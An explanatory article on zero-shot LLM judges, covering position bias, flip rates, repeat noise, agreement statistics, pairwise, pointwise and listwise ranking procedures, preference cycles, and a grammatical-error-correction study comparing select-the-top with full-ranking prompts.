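# Ranking outputs with a zero-shot LLM judge: the effects of prompt wording and candidate order

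## What is a zero-shot LLM judge, and how is its consistency measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model used to evaluate text. It receives a task, one or more answers to it, and an instruction for scoring or comparing them. It returns a verdict, such as a score, a winner or a ranking. The answers are called candidates, and they usually come from other language models. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses "judge" only for the model that evaluates, not for the model that produced the output. The distinction matters because one model can fill both roles in the same experiment.

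A judging prompt can be very short. *Pillars of Grammatical Error Correction* (2024), a comparison of systems that correct English, illustrates its prompt for GPT-4 with a faulty sentence and three systems' corrections:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | I likes turtles very much. |
| Candidate A | I like turtles very much. |
| Candidate B | I likes turtles very much. |
| Candidate C | I like turtles very much. |
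| Verdict, best to worst | C A B |

A candidate's slot is its place in the prompt. A is in the first slot, B in the second and C in the third. The judge ranks B last, which is correct because B keeps the mistake. But A and C are the same sentence, so their wording can't explain why C ranks above A. When a judge has to return a strict order, only the slot, the label and chance can determine how it ranks identical candidates. Real candidates are rarely identical, but they are often similar.

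A zero-shot judge works from instructions alone, with no training for the judging task and no worked examples in the prompt. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, also tried a prompt with three sample judgments (a win for A, a win for B and a tie). They kept the zero-shot prompt as their default because the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive and they could not tell whether the samples would introduce new biases. The definition also excludes language models fine-tuned to judge, and reward models, which score each response on its own. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, tests both kinds separately from prompted judges.

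A zero-shot prompt can still be elaborate. The simplest prompted judge in *JudgeBench* only states which response is better, while another writes its own reference answer before comparing the candidates. Most chat models have also already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Zheng and colleagues gave this as their reason for expecting such models to stand in for human raters.

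Researchers use these judges mainly to compare systems. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support dialogue, bases its main results on pairwise verdicts, in which the judge sees two candidates at a time. In a check of three judge models, any two gave the same label (win, loss or tie) on 66% to 76% of comparisons. A judge can also choose among several drafts of one text. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), three models each correct a sentence and the majority version is used. If there is no majority, one of the tested strategies has a fourth model choose. Verdicts are also used in training. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM judges as a source of reward signals.

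The harm from unreliable verdicts differs across these settings. Random errors partly cancel over hundreds of comparisons between two systems, but they can't cancel in a single choice among drafts. If the verdicts are used as training data, some of the labels will be arbitrary.

### Origins in 2023

Early in 2023, several groups had ChatGPT grade texts one at a time. In *Exploring ChatGPT's Ability to Rank Content*, from March of that year, Ji, Gong and colleagues (2023) asked it to rank five responses at once. The researchers, at the Beijing company Beike, collected 3,000 Chinese prompts of six kinds, from brainstorming to code, and had five models, including ChatGPT itself, answer each one. Three people from a group of 129 colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt, and the team averaged their rankings to get a human reference. ChatGPT judged the same responses using two kinds of prompt.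 A listwise prompt gives the judge three or more candidates together, and the one used here contained all five responses and asked for their order. A pointwise prompt contained one response and asked for a score from 1 to 5.

ChatGPT's rankings agreed moderately with human rankings. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.53 for the pointwise scores and 0.50 for the listwise rankings. The gap was much wider for the top choice, where ChatGPT matched people on 68% of prompts with pointwise scoring but only 35% with listwise ranking. Random guessing would match on 20%. On mathematics, the listwise rankings had the higher correlation, 0.51 against 0.35, but pointwise scoring still matched the human top choice more often.

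These figures are weak evidence against listwise judging itself. The five responses together often exceeded ChatGPT's length limit, so some were cut short, and Ji and colleagues blame this for much of the gap. They don't explain how they treated ties, which will be common when five responses are scored on a five-step scale, and they report no run with the responses in a different order. They proposed using ChatGPT's rankings as starting data for a reward model, but cautioned that a model trained on ChatGPT's preferences might never surpass ChatGPT.

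The practice became standard with a June 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, called MT-bench, collected about 3,000 votes on the answers from 58 expert raters, and compared those votes with GPT-4's. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. That result persuaded many people that an LLM judge could replace a panel of raters. But Zheng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the two answers, so the 85% figure, based on 859 of 1,343 votes, excludes the pairs on which order mattered. With ties and order-dependent pairs included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and the raters and 63% among the raters.

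### Measuring the effect of order

The standard test shows each pair of candidates to the judge twice, swapping their slots the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different candidate after the swap. The first-slot share is the share of all verdicts, over both orders, that go to the candidate shown first. A judge with no preference for either slot has a first-slot share of one half, so the distance from one half measures position bias, the systematic preference for a candidate because of its slot.

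Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders and never declares a tie:

| Outcome over the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts for the first slot | Verdicts for the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same candidate wins twice | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| First slot wins twice | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Second slot wins twice | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 90 |

The judge changes its choice on 30 of 100 pairs, a flip rate of 30%. Yet the first slot wins 110 of 200 verdicts, or 55%, which looks harmless. If the 30 unstable pairs were split evenly, with 15 favoring each slot, the first-slot share would be exactly 50% and the flip rate would still be 30%.

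The algebra is short. Write $f$ for the share of pairs on which the first slot wins twice and $s$ for the share on which the second slot does. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = f + s, \qquad \text{first-slot share} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{f - s}{2}.$$

If a judge favors the first slot on some pairs and the second slot on others, both biases raise the flip rate, but they cancel out in the first-slot share. The flip rate is therefore at least twice the distance between the first-slot share and one half, and it can be high even when the share is close to one half.

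Real judges differ in this way. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had two small OpenAI models compare school texts for readability in both orders. GPT-5.4-nano flipped on 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-mini on 20%, but nano favoured the first slot in 61% of its flips and mini in 97%. By the formula above, their first-slot shares are about 52% and 59%. The similar flip rates hide this difference between the judges, and nano's first-slot share alone would make it look nearly free of order effects, even though it flipped on more than a fifth of pairs.

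*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports both quantities for a larger group of judges. Minimax M2.7 is only 0.020 from one half but still flips on 18.1% of pairs. However, the paper's two columns should not be combined in the formula. Qwen 3 8B has a distance of 0.192, which would require a flip rate of at least 38.4%, but its reported rate is 18.9%. Norman and colleagues measured the two quantities in separate runs and allowed ties, which may explain the mismatch. Ties also affect the flip rate, because they count any change of verdict as a flip, including a move from a win to a tie.

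Terms vary from paper to paper. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, use "position consistency" for the share of pairs whose verdict stays the same when the candidates are swapped, which is one minus the flip rate, and "preference fairness" for how much the judge favours one position. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) also lists "conflict rate", the percentage of disagreement after a swap. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, instead uses "flip rate" for the share of 50 trials on one question that go against the majority verdict. The order of the candidates varied at random across those trials, so this rate mixes the effect of order with chance.

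### Separating order from chance

Judges also change their verdicts when the prompt stays the same. A language model normally picks each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Yagubyan notes that even at temperature 0, the way a provider batches requests and rounds numbers can alter the answer. Repeat noise is the share of verdicts that change when someone sends the identical prompt again. Excess flips are the flip rate minus repeat noise. If the judge in the example has a flip rate of 30% and repeat noise of 8%, its excess flips are 22 percentage points.

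Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, apply this subtraction to candidate order and to other irrelevant cues, such as a fake citation. They send every original prompt twice and every altered prompt once. They compare LLM judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The median typed model had a higher raw share of unchanged verdicts than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests. After the correction for repeat noise, it was steadier in only three, because much of its apparent resistance to the cues had been a low rate of random changes.

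The subtraction errs slightly on the low side, as Lukassen and colleagues point out, because a random change can undo a change that the order caused. A simple model gives an idea of the size. Let the swap alone reverse a share $b$ of two-way verdicts, and let chance independently reverse a share $r$. A flip shows up when exactly one of the two happens, so

$$\text{flip rate} = b + r - 2br, \qquad \text{excess flips} = b(1 - 2r).$$

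With a flip rate of 30% and repeat noise of 8%, $b$ is about 26%, somewhat more than the 22 points that subtraction gives.

The error becomes serious when the judge is noisy. A judge that decides by coin toss has repeat noise of 50% and a flip rate of 50%, so it has no excess flips and would look stable on that measure alone. Excess flips are therefore only informative alongside repeat noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues had a similar problem when studying changes of wording, where they apply the same correction. In a discarded pilot, one wrong decoding setting made their judge so noisy that subtracting the repeat noise could have removed the whole effect they later found. They now draw no conclusion from a corrected score when the judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of repeated prompts.

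### Comparing rankings, and comparing judges with people

Flip rates suit pairs. For longer lists, an experimenter can reorder the candidates at random before each run, which is called a shuffle, and compare the rankings that come back. Kendall's tau does this by going through every pair of candidates and checking whether both rankings put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ pairs in opposite orders and $n$ candidates without ties,

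$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones. Five candidates make ten pairs, so two rankings that differ only by a swap of two neighbours agree on nine pairs and disagree on one, which gives a tau of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau is the same wherever the swap occurs, but only a swap of the top two changes the winner, so anyone who needs only the best candidate should also check how often the winner stays the same.

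All of these measures compare a judge with itself and need no correct answers. To compare its verdicts with human labels, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters actually agree. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is the share on which they would agree if each picked labels at random, but as often as they really use them. If a judge and a human rater agree on 85% of pairs and each chooses the first slot half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.70. If they agree just as often but each chooses the first slot 90% of the time, $p_e$ rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to about 0.17, because two raters who nearly always answer "first" will often agree regardless of what they are reading.

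Kappa and raw agreement can be compared only if they cover the same items. For Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-bench, Norman and colleagues report 84.8% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.489, but the raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, so it cannot serve as $p_o$ in the formula. The order of the answers can also distort kappa. The usual loading script for RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, puts every preferred answer first. The human label is then always "first", so chance agreement equals observed agreement and every judge gets a kappa of zero. After Norman and colleagues randomised the order, their 21 judges had kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

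## How does a judge turn several outputs into a winner or a ranking?

Suppose seven systems have answered the same question, and someone wants to know which answer is best or how all seven rank. A judge can score each answer separately, compare the answers two at a time, or read all seven in one prompt. It can also pick the best of a small group again and again until one answer is left. These procedures need very different numbers of calls, meaning requests to the judge:

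| Procedure | Calls for $n$ candidates | 7 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | $n$ | 7 | 100 |
| Every pair, in one order | $n(n-1)/2$ | 21 | 4,950 |
| Every pair, in both orders | $n(n-1)$ | 42 | 9,900 |
| Best of three, until one is left | $(n-1)/2$, rounded up | 3 | 50 |
| One list | 1 | 1 | 1, if it fits in the prompt |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, because prompts vary in length. In 42 pairwise calls, the judge reads each of the seven answers 12 times, for a total of 84 readings. If it scores the answers separately or ranks them all in a single list, it reads each answer once.

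### Separate scores

In pointwise judging, the judge scores each candidate in a separate prompt, and a program then sorts the candidates by score. This means no candidate can benefit from its position in a prompt, and adding another candidate later takes only one more call.

The main difficulty is that many candidates get the same score. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models rate political texts from 1 to 9, for example on how negative a campaign advertisement was. The scores clustered on a few numbers, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. A program that sorts such scores needs a rule for ties. If it keeps tied candidates in the order it received them, that order partly decides the ranking, even though the judge never saw it.

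### Pairwise verdicts and the Bradley-Terry model

The simplest way to combine pairwise verdicts is to count each candidate's wins. With seven candidates and every pair judged in both orders, each candidate takes part in 12 comparisons, and one that wins nine ranks above one that wins seven. A tie counts as half a win for each side. If the judge picks a different winner when the order is swapped, each candidate gets one win from that pair.

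Win counts become unfair when some candidates face stronger opponents than others, which can easily happen when there are too many pairs to compare them all. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. It gives each candidate $i$ a strength $z_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i} + e^{z_j}}.$$

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. One candidate's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Equally strong candidates each win half the time, and a difference of $\ln 3$, about 1.1, gives the stronger one a 75% chance of winning.

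Suppose A beats B in three of four comparisons, B beats C in three of four, and the judge never compares A with C. A's fitted strength is then $\ln 3$ above B's, and B's is $\ln 3$ above C's, so the model predicts that A would beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Such indirect comparisons let researchers skip most pairs. One data set that Licht and colleagues used covers 935 campaign advertisements but has human verdicts on only 9,489 pairs, about 2% of the total.

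When the judge compares every pair equally often, the model produces the same order as counting wins. With only seven candidates, it is therefore mainly useful for estimating how far apart they are. If a candidate never loses, a higher strength always fits the verdicts better, so the model has no finite estimate for that candidate. Programs therefore usually penalize extreme strengths.

### One prompt for the whole list

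With a listwise prompt, the judge returns either only the label of the best candidate (a select-the-top prompt) or all the labels in order of quality (a full-ranking prompt). Much of the work on full rankings comes from search engines, where the judge ranks passages by relevance to a query. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced RankGPT, an early full-ranking prompt. The judge returns only the passages' numbers, most relevant first, without scores.

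A judge asked for a full ranking sometimes returns an invalid one. Over 97 search queries, GPT-3.5 left out 153 passages, repeated 14 and refused to rank seven times, typically on the grounds that no passage was relevant. GPT-4 left out only one passage and repeated none, but refused 11 times. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones may make fewer such errors, but a program that reads full rankings still needs a rule for handling faulty replies.

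RankGPT adds missing passages to the end of the ranking in their original order. An omitted candidate therefore comes last however good it is, and if the judge omits two, their original order determines which ranks higher. If a reply about seven candidates has seven labels and one appears twice, another candidate must be missing, and the program also has to choose which mention of the repeated candidate counts. Sending the prompt again is safer than repairing the reply, and anyone who repairs replies should report how many.

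### Small groups and sliding windows

A long list of candidates may not fit in one prompt. Setwise selection instead shows the judge a small group at a time, and the judge names only the best candidate. A sorting algorithm determines which group comes next. Zhuang and colleagues proposed the method for search, and Podolak, Perić and colleagues (2025) reran and extended it in *Beyond Reproducibility*.

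A judge that compares three outputs at a time can find the best of seven in three calls, because each call eliminates two. For example, it might choose A from A, B and C, then D from D, E and F, and finally A from A, D and G. Finding the runner-up takes two more calls, because B, C, D and G have all lost only to A and the judge can compare only three of them at once.

Having the judge rank each group in full saves a call. If it ranked the groups A, B, C and A, D, G from best to worst, only B or D can be second, and one more call decides between them. *LISTK* (Shin, Chang and Nargesian, 2026) builds tournaments of this kind for database queries, using a model fine-tuned for ranking. The saving in calls applies to any judge, but the system's accuracy may not carry over to zero-shot judges.

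For a longer ranking, such as the best ten of a hundred, setwise selection can use heapsort. This algorithm arranges the candidates in a tree in which every parent beats its children, so the best candidate is at the top. It removes that candidate, repairs the tree along one branch and repeats. Since one setwise prompt can compare a parent with several children at once, the tree can have fewer levels, and each repair takes fewer calls. Finding the best $k$ of $n$ candidates with $c$ children per parent takes a number of calls roughly proportional to $n + k \log_c n$.

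Podolak and colleagues also developed a faster version for lists that already have a rough order. It sorts the top $k$ candidates first, then shows the judge the weakest of these alongside a few new ones. If the weakest wins, all the new ones drop out. The researchers deliberately introduced a position bias by putting that candidate in the first slot and telling the judge to choose the first slot when relevance is similar. The method needed 23% fewer calls than the original and produced slightly better rankings. However, it relies on a good earlier ranking, which may not exist for the outputs of competing systems.

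RankGPT uses sliding windows instead. To rank eight passages with a window of four and a step of two, the judge ranks the passages in places 5 to 8, then 3 to 6, then 1 to 4. The best two passages of each window move on to the next, so a good passage can climb from the bottom to the top in one pass. For 100 passages, RankGPT uses windows of 20 and steps of 10. The paper counts this as ten calls, although nine windows cover the list. With a perfect judge, one pass would put the ten best passages in the right order and leave the rest only partly sorted.

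A passage that starts near the bottom has to do well in every window to reach the top, so a judge's mistakes can keep it from getting there. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the top ten scored 65.8 out of 100 on nDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking quality, when the passages started in keyword search order. They scored only 25.2 from a random order and 32.8 from the reversed order, both worse than the 50.6 of the keyword search alone. Starting from the keyword search order, two more passes raised the score only to 67.0, and the quality of the top-ranked passage fell.

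### Reading the verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program can take the verdict either from the finished text or from these probabilities.

Reading the verdict from the judge's text works with any model and lets the judge reason before it decides. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask the judge to explain its choice and then write A, B or C (for a tie) inside double square brackets, so that a program can find the answer. But the letter is the same whether the judge prefers A slightly or overwhelmingly.

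The probabilities preserve that difference. For a pair or a group, the program compares the probabilities of the candidates' labels at the point where the judge has to answer. For a single candidate, it can ask whether the answer is correct and use the probability of "Yes" as a share of "Yes" and "No" together. With a scale from 1 to 9, it can take the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

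$$s = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} P(k)}.$$

Suppose a judge scores two answers, and 7 is the most probable score for both, at 60%. For the first answer, 8 has a probability of 30% and 6 has 10%. For the second, 8 has 10% and 6 has 30%. The written scores are tied at 7, but the averages weighted by probability are 7.2 and 6.8.

Many commercial services reveal only a few of the probabilities, which limits this method. When Licht and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o, at least one of the nine scores was missing from the 20 most likely tokens for more than 90% of texts. A missing score must have had a probability below 5%, so the effect on the average is often small. Overconfidence is a more serious problem, because if a model puts nearly all the probability on one score, the weighted average is almost the same as the written score. Licht and colleagues avoided asking for reasoning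 first because earlier work had found that it can distort the probabilities in this way.

### What the judge gains from seeing candidates together

Sometimes the right choice depends on what the other candidates are. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the median as an example. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but if a 1 replaces the 8, the median is 2. If a judge scores each candidate separately and always gives the same candidate the same score, then the scores of 2 and 5 don't change when the 8 is replaced. The same one of the two scores higher in both sets, so picking the highest score must fail in at least one of them. A judge that sees all three numbers can choose 5 in the first set and 2 in the second.

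The argument covers any criterion that depends on the other candidates, such as which draft is the most typical or which answer disagrees with the rest. It also applies to pairwise verdicts, because a prompt that contains only 2 and 5 gives no information about the third number. A program can sometimes get around the limit, for example by sorting scores that measure size and taking the middle one. If an answer's quality depends on that answer alone, as the correctness of a proof does, the argument gives no reason to prefer showing the judge all the candidates together.

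A judge that sees all the candidates may still compare them poorly. Li and colleagues gave a model with two billion parameters sets of three, five or seven tools and asked which one had the median fee. Without training for the task, it was right 25% of the time, and 21% of the time when asked for the one tool whose function no other tool shared. Random guessing would be right 14–33% of the time, depending on the size of the set. Training on such tasks raised accuracy to at least 99% on similar examples, and to 81–83% on median questions with unfamiliar numbers and wording. The study tested only this small model, and larger ones may not need this training.

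### Are comparisons more accurate than scores?

A second answer can give the judge a useful reference point even when the quality of each answer depends on that answer alone. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MENLO* with pairs of responses in 47 language varieties. People had graded each response from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched what a native speaker would write. Eight models graded the responses either one or two per prompt. When the judge saw two, it still gave each response only a grade, and the researchers inferred its preference from the grades.

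All eight models matched people's preferences (win, loss or tie) more often when the prompt contained two responses (50–59% of pairs) than when they graded each response separately (37–45%). The average gain was about 15 percentage points. Adding three graded examples to the pointwise prompt hardly changed this gap, so seeing a second, ungraded response helped the models more than seeing three other responses with grades.

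Licht and colleagues reached a different conclusion for scores weighted by probability. They agree that pairwise verdicts are better than plain written scores, but found that weighted scores mostly match or beat pairwise verdicts. The table shows zero-shot results for two of their models, as Spearman correlations with a ranking based on human comparisons:

| Model and method | Negativity of advertisements | Fear of immigration | Political grandstanding |
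|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, pairwise | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, weighted scores | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, pairwise | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, weighted scores | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Weighted scores gave the better order in all six comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny. But Llama's weighted scores measured how far apart the texts were less accurately than its pairwise results did on all three data sets, because the model was too confident for weighting to spread its scores out much.

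The two studies are compatible, since Whitehouse and colleagues did not use weighted scores in their comparison. Scoring candidates separately takes little compute and is competitive when token probabilities are available, but showing the judge two candidates together is better when only its text output is available. The question remains open for answers to ordinary chatbot requests, since one study concerns native-like language and the other political texts.

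The choice of procedure can change the winner. Feng and colleagues had 13 models both score answers and compare them in pairs. When six different models had written the answers, the higher-scoring answer also won the direct comparison in 46–78% of cases, depending on the judge. When one model had written all the answers, this fell to 20–42%. Picking winners at random, with no ties, would produce agreement about half the time, so rates this low probably reflect many ties.

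### Preference cycles

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its preferences form a cycle, and any ranking must go against at least one verdict. Counting wins produces a three-way tie, and the Bradley-Terry model estimates equal strengths for all three candidates. In a knockout, the winner depends on the schedule, because the candidate that sits out the first match always wins. If A meets B first, for example, A wins and then loses to C. Scoring candidates separately or asking the judge for a single full ranking rules out cycles, but does not by itself make the results more accurate.

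Feng and colleagues created a test called SAGE to measure such contradictions. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easier version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the harder one. SAGE counts the fewest of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 judges, averaged 1.1 changes per question in the easier version and 4.1 in the harder one. The least consistent judges averaged 4.4 and 8.9.

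Most of these contradictions are order effects, not cycles. If swapping two answers changes the verdict, at least one of the two verdicts on that pair has to be changed to make them consistent. Swapping changed Gemini's verdict on 7.2% of pairs in the easier version and 25.0% in the harder one, which accounts for 1.08 and 3.75 of the necessary changes per question. That leaves only about 0.01 and 0.33 changes per question for contradictions between different pairs.

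These remainders limit how common cycles can be. Breaking a cycle of three preferences that each hold in both orders takes two changes, so at most about 16% of the harder questions and fewer than 1% of the easier ones can contain such a cycle for Gemini. For the harder questions, the same calculation gives a maximum of 8% for GPT-5-Chat and 43% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The true rates may be much lower. GPT-5-Chat's maximum is low partly because its verdict depended on candidate order for 44% of the harder pairs, and those pairs cannot be part of such a cycle.

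In *LLM-RankFusion*, Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues (2026) had seven models compare 100 search passages per query in both orders, treated every order-dependent verdict as a tie, and counted the cycles. GPT-4 produced about 79 cycles among 161,700 possible groups of three, or 0.05%, and the other models produced between 10 and 105. Inconsistencies that involved ties were much more common, at 2.8% of groups for GPT-4. In most of these, the judge tied A with B and B with C but not A with C. This need not be a mistake, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

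Inconsistencies can do more damage when a sorting algorithm uses only some of the comparisons. Bubblesort compares neighboring passages and swaps them if they are in the wrong order, so one wrong judgment can stop a good passage from moving up. When Zeng and colleagues reversed the starting order, the quality score of GPT-4's top ten fell from 72.0 to 67.7 with bubblesort, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 65.4 to 41.5. With heapsort, the scores fell by only 0.5 and 2.6 points, respectively.

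Feng and colleagues suspect that judges contradict themselves because they change their criteria from pair to pair. A judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for detail and C to A for clarity. To test this, they had the judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair. The share of pairs with an order-dependent verdict fell by 16.1%, but the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by only 11.0%. Since order effects make up nearly all of those changes, the two should have fallen by about the same percentage. If both figures come from the same runs, fixed criteria made verdicts less dependent on order but did not reduce the contradictions between pairs, and may have increased them.

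## Does it matter whether the prompt asks for the best output or a full ranking?

In the most direct published test, which used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, asking for a full ranking identified the best output slightly less reliably than asking only for the best output. Later experiments with other models mostly found the full ranking less reliable too, but nearly all of them also changed something besides what the prompt asked for. The advantage of a full ranking is that it gives more information for the same single call.

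### The grammatical error correction experiment

Omelianchuk, Liubonko and colleagues ran this test in *Pillars of Grammatical Error Correction*. They had several systems correct the same sentences, showed the corrections to gpt-4-0613, and used the correction it put first. They measured the results on two standard sets of sentences with human corrections, the CoNLL-2014 test set (about 1,300 sentences) and BEA-dev (about 4,400).

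The score is called F0.5. Precision is the share of a system's changes that match the human corrections, and recall is the share of the human corrections that the system made. F0.5 combines the two but gives precision more weight, because an unnecessary change to a correct sentence is usually worse than a missed error:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

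A system with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 66.7. With the two figures reversed, it scores only 44.4.

The select-the-top and full-ranking prompts differed only in the answer they requested. Only the correction in first place counts toward the score, so the experiment measures how well the judge picks the best correction with each prompt and doesn't test the order of the others.

The researchers ran each prompt with seven candidates and with three. The seven came from the systems with the best scores on CoNLL-2014. To get the three, the researchers grouped these systems by how similar their corrections were and took one from each group. Every prompt ran four times at temperature 1, with the candidates in a new random order each time. The table gives the mean F0.5 of the four runs, plus or minus two standard deviations:

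| Test set and number of candidates | Select-the-top prompt | Full-ranking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2014, seven | 68.4 ± 0.5 | 67.3 ± 0.7 |
| CoNLL-2014, three | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 68.7 ± 0.5 |
| BEA-dev, seven | 56.1 ± 0.3 | 55.8 ± 0.4 |
| BEA-dev, three | 58.1 ± 0.1 | 57.2 ± 0.3 |

The select-the-top prompt scored higher in all four comparisons, by between 0.3 and 1.1 points. Other ways of combining the same seven systems give an idea of how much that is:

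| Method | CoNLL-2014 | BEA-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice for each sentence (estimate) | 66.8 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4, full-ranking prompt | 67.3 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4, select-the-top prompt | 68.4 | 56.1 |
| Best single system | 67.9 | 58.6 |
| GRECO, a model trained to score corrections | 69.2 | 60.0 |
| Majority voting over edits | 71.8 | 62.9 |
| Best candidate for each sentence (oracle) | 84.2 | 74.7 |

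The first row is an estimate from the published precision and recall of the seven systems. The oracle uses the human corrections to pick the best candidate every time, so no judge choosing among these candidates could do better. Majority voting can exceed that limit because it works on single edits. It keeps a change if at least four of the seven systems made it, so it can produce a sentence that none of them wrote.

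On CoNLL-2014, GPT-4 did better than using the best single system for every sentence when prompted to select the top output, but worse when prompted for a full ranking. Both prompts were close to random choice. The select-the-top prompt achieved about 9% of the possible improvement from random choice to the oracle, and the full-ranking prompt about 3%. On BEA-dev, both scored slightly below the random estimate. The judge still helped slightly as one vote among several. When Omelianchuk and colleagues added its choices among three candidates to a vote between two stronger methods, the CoNLL-2014 score rose from 72.5 to 72.8.

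### Is the difference larger than chance?

The ± figures in the first table describe how much single runs vary. The mean of four runs is more certain than any one of them. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the runs with each prompt, the standard error of the gap between the two means is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{4} + \frac{s_2^2}{4}}.$$

The paper lists the score of every run, which allows the calculation:

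| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2014, seven | 1.05 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| CoNLL-2014, three | 0.38 | 0.13 | 2.9 |
| BEA-dev, seven | 0.33 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| BEA-dev, three | 0.88 | 0.09 | 10.2 |

The first and last gaps are clearly larger than the variation between runs, and in both cases the worst select-the-top run beat the best full-ranking run. The other two gaps fall just short of the usual 5% significance level, which requires a ratio above 2 when there are only four runs per prompt. The published scores have one decimal place, which is coarse for gaps this small. Still, the select-the-top prompt would very probably do better again in a rerun with the same model, prompts and sentences.

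That conclusion is narrow because the standard error covers only the variation between runs. All four runs used the same sentences, so the standard error leaves out the uncertainty that comes from which sentences are in the test set, and more runs would not reduce it. Suppose the two prompts lead to different corrections for 130 of the 1,300 sentences in CoNLL-2014, and the select-the-top prompt's choice is better for 75 of them. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about one time in ten. A paired bootstrap would measure this uncertainty by drawing 1,300 sentences at random from the test set, allowing repeats, scoring both prompts on them, and doing this thousands of times to see how often each prompt wins.

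The standard error also doesn't account for variation across prompt wordings or models. The experiment used only one prompt of each kind, so the gap could come from some other difference between the two prompts rather than from whether they ask for the best output or a full ranking. The judge was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far weaker than the judges of late 2026, and the experiment can't show whether the gap has grown, shrunk or disappeared since.

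The runs also can't separate the effect of candidate order from chance, because each run used both a new order and new random sampling at temperature 1, and the researchers didn't repeat any order. The small spread between runs doesn't mean that GPT-4 kept choosing the same corrections, since changes for better and for worse largely cancel out over a thousand sentences.

### What could explain the gap?

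Omelianchuk and colleagues suggest that scores may have been lower with seven candidates, and with the full-ranking prompt, because it is harder to choose among many similar options. They didn't test this explanation. Their three candidates were both fewer and more distinct, so the experiment can't separate the effect of number from the effect of similarity.

The precision and recall figures fit a different explanation for the effect of the number of candidates, which is that having more candidates makes it easier for GPT-4 to find one that changes too much. With the select-the-top prompt on CoNLL-2014, going from three candidates to seven raised recall from 58.3 to 59.7 and lowered precision from 72.4 to 70.9. If the harder task had simply made GPT-4's choices more random, recall should have fallen and precision should have risen, because random choice gives a recall of about 47 and a precision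 of about 75. The researchers note that GPT-4 favors high-recall outputs, meaning corrections that change more. This preference is so strong that its choices had higher recall than any of the seven systems, the highest of which was 56.5. GPT-4 also made too many changes when it corrected the sentences itself, with a precision of only 59.0.

The difficulty of the choice is an even less convincing explanation for the gap between the prompts, since both present the same candidates. A full ranking of seven has 5,040 possible answers, but the judge writes the best label first, and later labels can't change it. Asking for a full ranking can affect the winner only by changing how the model evaluates the candidates before it writes the first label. This may happen, but the experiment provides no evidence about how.

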